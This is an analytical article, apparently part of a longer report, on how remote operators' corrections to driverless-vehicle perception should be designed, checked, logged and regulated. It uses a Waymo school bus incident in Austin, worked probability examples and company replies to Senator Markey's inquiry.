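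On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported recalls of all 4,488 Waymo cars for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The Austin case involves a different problem, and the NTSB had not named its probable cause by early December. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

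### How one word can release a vehicle

The agent's answer removed the car's reason for stopping, much as deleting an obstacle would, although the agent did not steer the car or choose its path.

The wording may have made a mistake easier to make, because the question asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. An agent could answer "No" to mean that it wasn't a school bus, that its signals were off, or only that no signals were visible in the picture, which is not a good reason to drive on. Nobody has shown that this confusion caused the agent's answer, but a designer can easily prevent it. The interface could ask only whether the stop arm is out, offer "yes", "no" and "can't tell", and keep the car stopped unless the answer is "no". It could also require the agent to click on the folded stop arm before the car may move.

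What the operator sees matters as much as the words. A still image taken between flashes can show a strobing light as unlit, and a passing van can hide a school bus's stop arm. A few seconds of video would help with both.

The software also has to decide how much weight to give the answer. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that the signals are on, and the agent answers "No" in 5% of cases where they are on and 95% of cases where they are off. In 1,000 such stops, the agent says "No" in 45 of the 900 where the signals are on and 95 of the 100 where they are off. The signals are therefore on in 45 of the 140 cases where the agent says "No", or 32%. For this to fall below 1%, the agent could wrongly say "No" only about once in every 1,000 stops where the signals are on. Waymo has not published how its software weighs such answers.

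Waymo says its cars can reject an agent's advice. But a collision check might well have found nothing wrong in Austin, because a car can pass a school bus illegally without hitting anyone. The car needed to stop because a child might step into the road, and the evidence for that risk was the signal the agent had said was not there. A useful check therefore has to cover the relevant traffic rule as well as the objects in the car's path.

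### Which mistakes cost most

| Setting | The operator removes something real | The operator adds something false |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | The vehicle may hit it | The vehicle stops or takes a detour |
| Search and rescue | A casualty may get no help | Medics make a wasted trip |
| Weapons use | A real threat remains | An attack may kill people who pose no threat |

For a car, deleting a real obstacle is usually a worse mistake than keeping a false one. The probability below which the car should go depends on how bad each error is relative to the other, as it does when an operator decides whether to keep a detector's box. If wrongly releasing the car is 1,000 times as bad as making it wait needlessly, it should go only if the probability that the obstacle is real is below about 0.1%. In the example, that probability is still 32% after the "No", so the car should stay where it is.

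Needless stops can still do harm. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes hundreds of Waymo cars that stalled in intersections during a San Francisco blackout and blocked emergency vehicles. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to move a stalled Waymo. An operator who adds a false obstacle in the wrong place could have the same effect, although this did not cause the stops described here. On a fast road, an unexpected stop could also cause a rear-end collision.

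In search and rescue, deleting a real casualty is a more serious error than adding a false one, because afterwards no one may have a reason to go back. If the operator mistakes the coat in the market for a casualty, a medic discovers the mistake on arrival. A wasted trip can also be dangerous, but the team can weigh that risk before sending medics.

With weapons, wrongly marking a target is usually worse than wrongly removing one. An operator who marks a civilian vehicle as a military target may cause deaths, while one who removes a real target often has time to look again. Defence against incoming missiles is an exception, because ignoring a real missile could also kill people within seconds.

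The name of a control is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an edit is. Relabelling a casualty as clothing can do the same harm as deleting the casualty's marker, and relabelling a bus driver's stop arm as an advertising sign can let a stopped car drive on. Designers should ask what each edit would let the machine do that it otherwise would not.

### Matching the check to the edit

*Graded authority* means letting operators make some changes at once and requiring more evidence for others. For a search robot, a car and an armed system, the grades might look like this:

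| Edit | What happens before it takes effect | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Add a casualty or an obstacle | Nothing | There is no check to fail |
| Relabel an object without changing any plan | Nothing | There is no check to fail |
| Delete an obstacle | The software compares the edit with other sensor evidence | The vehicle waits and a second person reviews the edit |
| Delete a casualty | A second person looks, or the robot returns for another view | The marker stays on the map as "doubtful" |
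| Add a target for a weapon | Separate sensor evidence and a second person must support it | No attack takes place |

Operators should be able to add obstacles and casualties freely because these edits usually make a machine more cautious, and an operator who sees a child near a robot has no time to consult a colleague. The team still needs a way to undo these edits, since a few mistaken obstacles could trap a robot in one aisle of the market.

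A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each would wrongly mark 2% of real obstacles as clear. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same obstacle only 0.04% of the time. If both look at the same misleading image and the second reviewer repeats half of the first reviewer's mistakes, the rate is 1%. The second reviewer should therefore judge the scene before seeing the first answer, preferably from another camera.

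The extra review also delays correct edits. If each person clears 96% of harmless obstacles and their failures are independent, requiring both to clear an obstacle raises the share of harmless obstacles that keep a vehicle waiting from 4% to about 8%. A second agent also has to be available, and in February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars. Reviewing every answer twice would be wasteful, but a company could require a second review only for answers that release a vehicle from a stop.

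Waymo and Tesla already limit what some agents may do, according to their replies to Senator Markey's inquiry, which were published in one file with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Waymo says its software matches each request with an agent certified for that task. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Tesla says its operators can take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph. These limits depend on the agent's training and the kind of control. Reading a school bus's signals might look simple by those measures, even though a wrong answer can be dangerous.

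An answer also needs an expiry time. May Mobility says in its reply that its system blocks expired commands. For a stopped car, the relevant delay is the age of the picture when the car starts to move, including the time the agent spends looking at it. If the connection takes 150 milliseconds in each direction and the agent takes five seconds, the car acts on a picture 5.3 seconds old. A bus driver could extend a stop arm in that time. The software should compare the scene the agent judged with the current one and ask the agent again if anything relevant has changed. Speed limits and previews, like those in perception modification, add protection if the check misses something.

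### When the machine can refuse

The senator's office reports that all seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. According to Interiano, Aurora's driverless trucks follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way. May Mobility's vehicles can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Waymo describes a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter that route.

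The cyclist is an easy case for a machine veto because the car had newer information about somebody on the route the agent had suggested. There was no disagreement about what the sensors had already reported.

A software veto is harder to justify when the sensors are at fault, which is often why the vehicle needed help. If the lidar detects steam as a solid object, the operator clears it, and the software checks the correction against the same lidar, the car won't move. The operator's correction would then work only when the car didn't need it. Brecht and colleagues raised the same problem with shared control.

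The veto should rest on evidence other than the disputed detection. Radar, for example, mostly passes through steam. Suppose that after the operator clears the area, there is still a 2% chance that the object is solid. The radar detects 95% of solid objects of this kind and gives a false signal in 5% of cases where there is only steam. If the radar detects nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If it detects something, the chance rises to 28%, and the car should refuse to proceed. Another lidar reading would add almost no evidence, because the lidar would detect the steam whether or not there was a solid object.

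The second source has to be able to detect the object. Radar may barely detect a cardboard box, so a lack of radar returns doesn't show that the road is clear. If no independent sensor covers the area, the software could accept the correction after a second person agrees, and let the vehicle creep forward while the operator watches. If operators use this procedure every day, the veto no longer protects anyone, so the company should count how often they use it.

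A remote operator also depends on the machine's cameras. If mud covers the lens, the operator may know that the picture is bad but can't know what is behind the mud. Changing who has the final say can't solve that problem remotely. Motional said in its reply that it may send staff to a vehicle when remote assistance fails. A search team can send another robot or a person.

The school bus case calls for a stricter veto than the steam case. The software could refuse to pass the bus while its own detector still reported flashing lights or an extended arm, whatever the agent said. The car would sometimes wait for a bus whose signals were off, but the bus will normally drive away soon. Because the wait is usually short and a wrong release could kill a child, the detector's report is reason enough to stay. The same rule could leave the car stuck at a phantom obstacle on an empty road, because the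 obstacle may never go away.

### Recording who changed what

To find out why a correction went wrong, investigators need to know what the machine reported, what the operator saw and what the machine did next. For each edit, the system should store:

- the original detection and its confidence score
- the exact question, the possible answers and the answer given
- the images on the operator's screen, with the time of each
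- the operator's identity and that of any second reviewer
- the result of every automatic check
- the time when the edit took effect, and the time when it ended.

The companies' replies show that parts of this are common practice. Aurora records each remote session from the moment a specialist opens the software and links the recording to the specialist's user ID. Tesla logs every remote action and audits selected sessions each week. May Mobility puts its agents' proposals in the vehicle log and records the agents' screens. After a session ends, it does not keep the raw data streamed to the agent, so the screen recording may be the only record of what the agent saw.

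A log of edits doesn't show which ones were wrong. In the Austin case, an entry reading "school bus with active signals: no" would have looked like an ordinary correction, but the bus had external cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms. Koopman thinks most reports of Waymo violations have come from Austin because its buses have such cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses. A company that reviews only complaints and crashes will miss wrong edits that nobody filmed. It should also check a random sample of releases against the vehicle's later sensor data.

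When staff's work is recorded, an agent who expects punishment for every wrong answer may stop answering "can't tell", or may refuse to clear anything. Aurora says it investigates user errors to find improvements in its tools and processes, and that it doesn't retaliate against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns. This approach is sensible if a confusing question or a poor camera view could have caused the error.

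### Who is responsible?

Companies that use remote assistance generally describe the software as the driver. In its reply, Nuro calls its system "the only driver and operator" of a driverless vehicle. On this view, an agent's answer is advice, and the software is responsible for acting on it. Feiler and Diermeyer instead made the operator responsible for the area he or she has cleared. Neither description makes clear who is responsible in a case like Austin's, where the agent had no control over the car but the car drove on after the agent's answer. An employer could blame the agent for the answer while telling customers that agents don't control the cars. Longo warned about this kind of outcome.

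European Union rules also leave the driving to the vehicle. According to Schrank and colleagues' summary of Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers highly automated vehicles, a remote assistant must always be ready to support a vehicle that approaches the limits of the conditions it can handle. The assistant may start a minimum-risk manoeuvre (such as a safe stop), confirm manoeuvres that the vehicle suggests, select or change the itinerary, and help passengers.

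This list does not include editing what the vehicle perceives. A manufacturer might fit a correction within the list by having the car propose "drive on through the steam" and ask the assistant to confirm. Letting an assistant draw an area in which the car ignores every detection looks harder to fit.

In Germany, the remote person's legal title is *technical supervisor*. The Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires one for vehicles with an autonomous driving function. The supervisor must be a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve manoeuvres. They may approve an alternative manoeuvre only if the vehicle's data are sufficient to judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic.

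The German law also requires the vehicle to refuse a manoeuvre specified by the supervisor if it would endanger people, and to put itself into a minimum-risk state. The vehicle's keeper must store data, including the times when the supervisor approved alternative manoeuvres. These duties cover several of the protections in a graded system, but they concern manoeuvres rather than corrections to perception. A wrong correction to the perception output could cause the software to classify a dangerous manoeuvre as safe and fail to refuse it.

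American rules are less specific about remote operators. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance. Its inquiry was not a Senate committee investigation, and it relied on what the companies chose to disclose. All seven companies refused to tell the office how often people intervene. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can tell how rare wrong answers like the one in Austin are.

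The inquiry also found that about half of Waymo's agents work overseas and need only a local driving licence. The agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, so the concern about overseas staff does not apply directly, but the office has asked whether that agent had an American licence, and the question remains open. Markey has urged NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on legislation.

For now, NHTSA can press for a recall when a vehicle's software is unsafe, while the NTSB can only make recommendations. Neither route works quickly. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students travelled to and from school. An NHTSA official emailed the company to ask whether it would (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, according to Shepardson, and seven weeks later the car on East Oltorf Street was operating during the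 morning pick-up.
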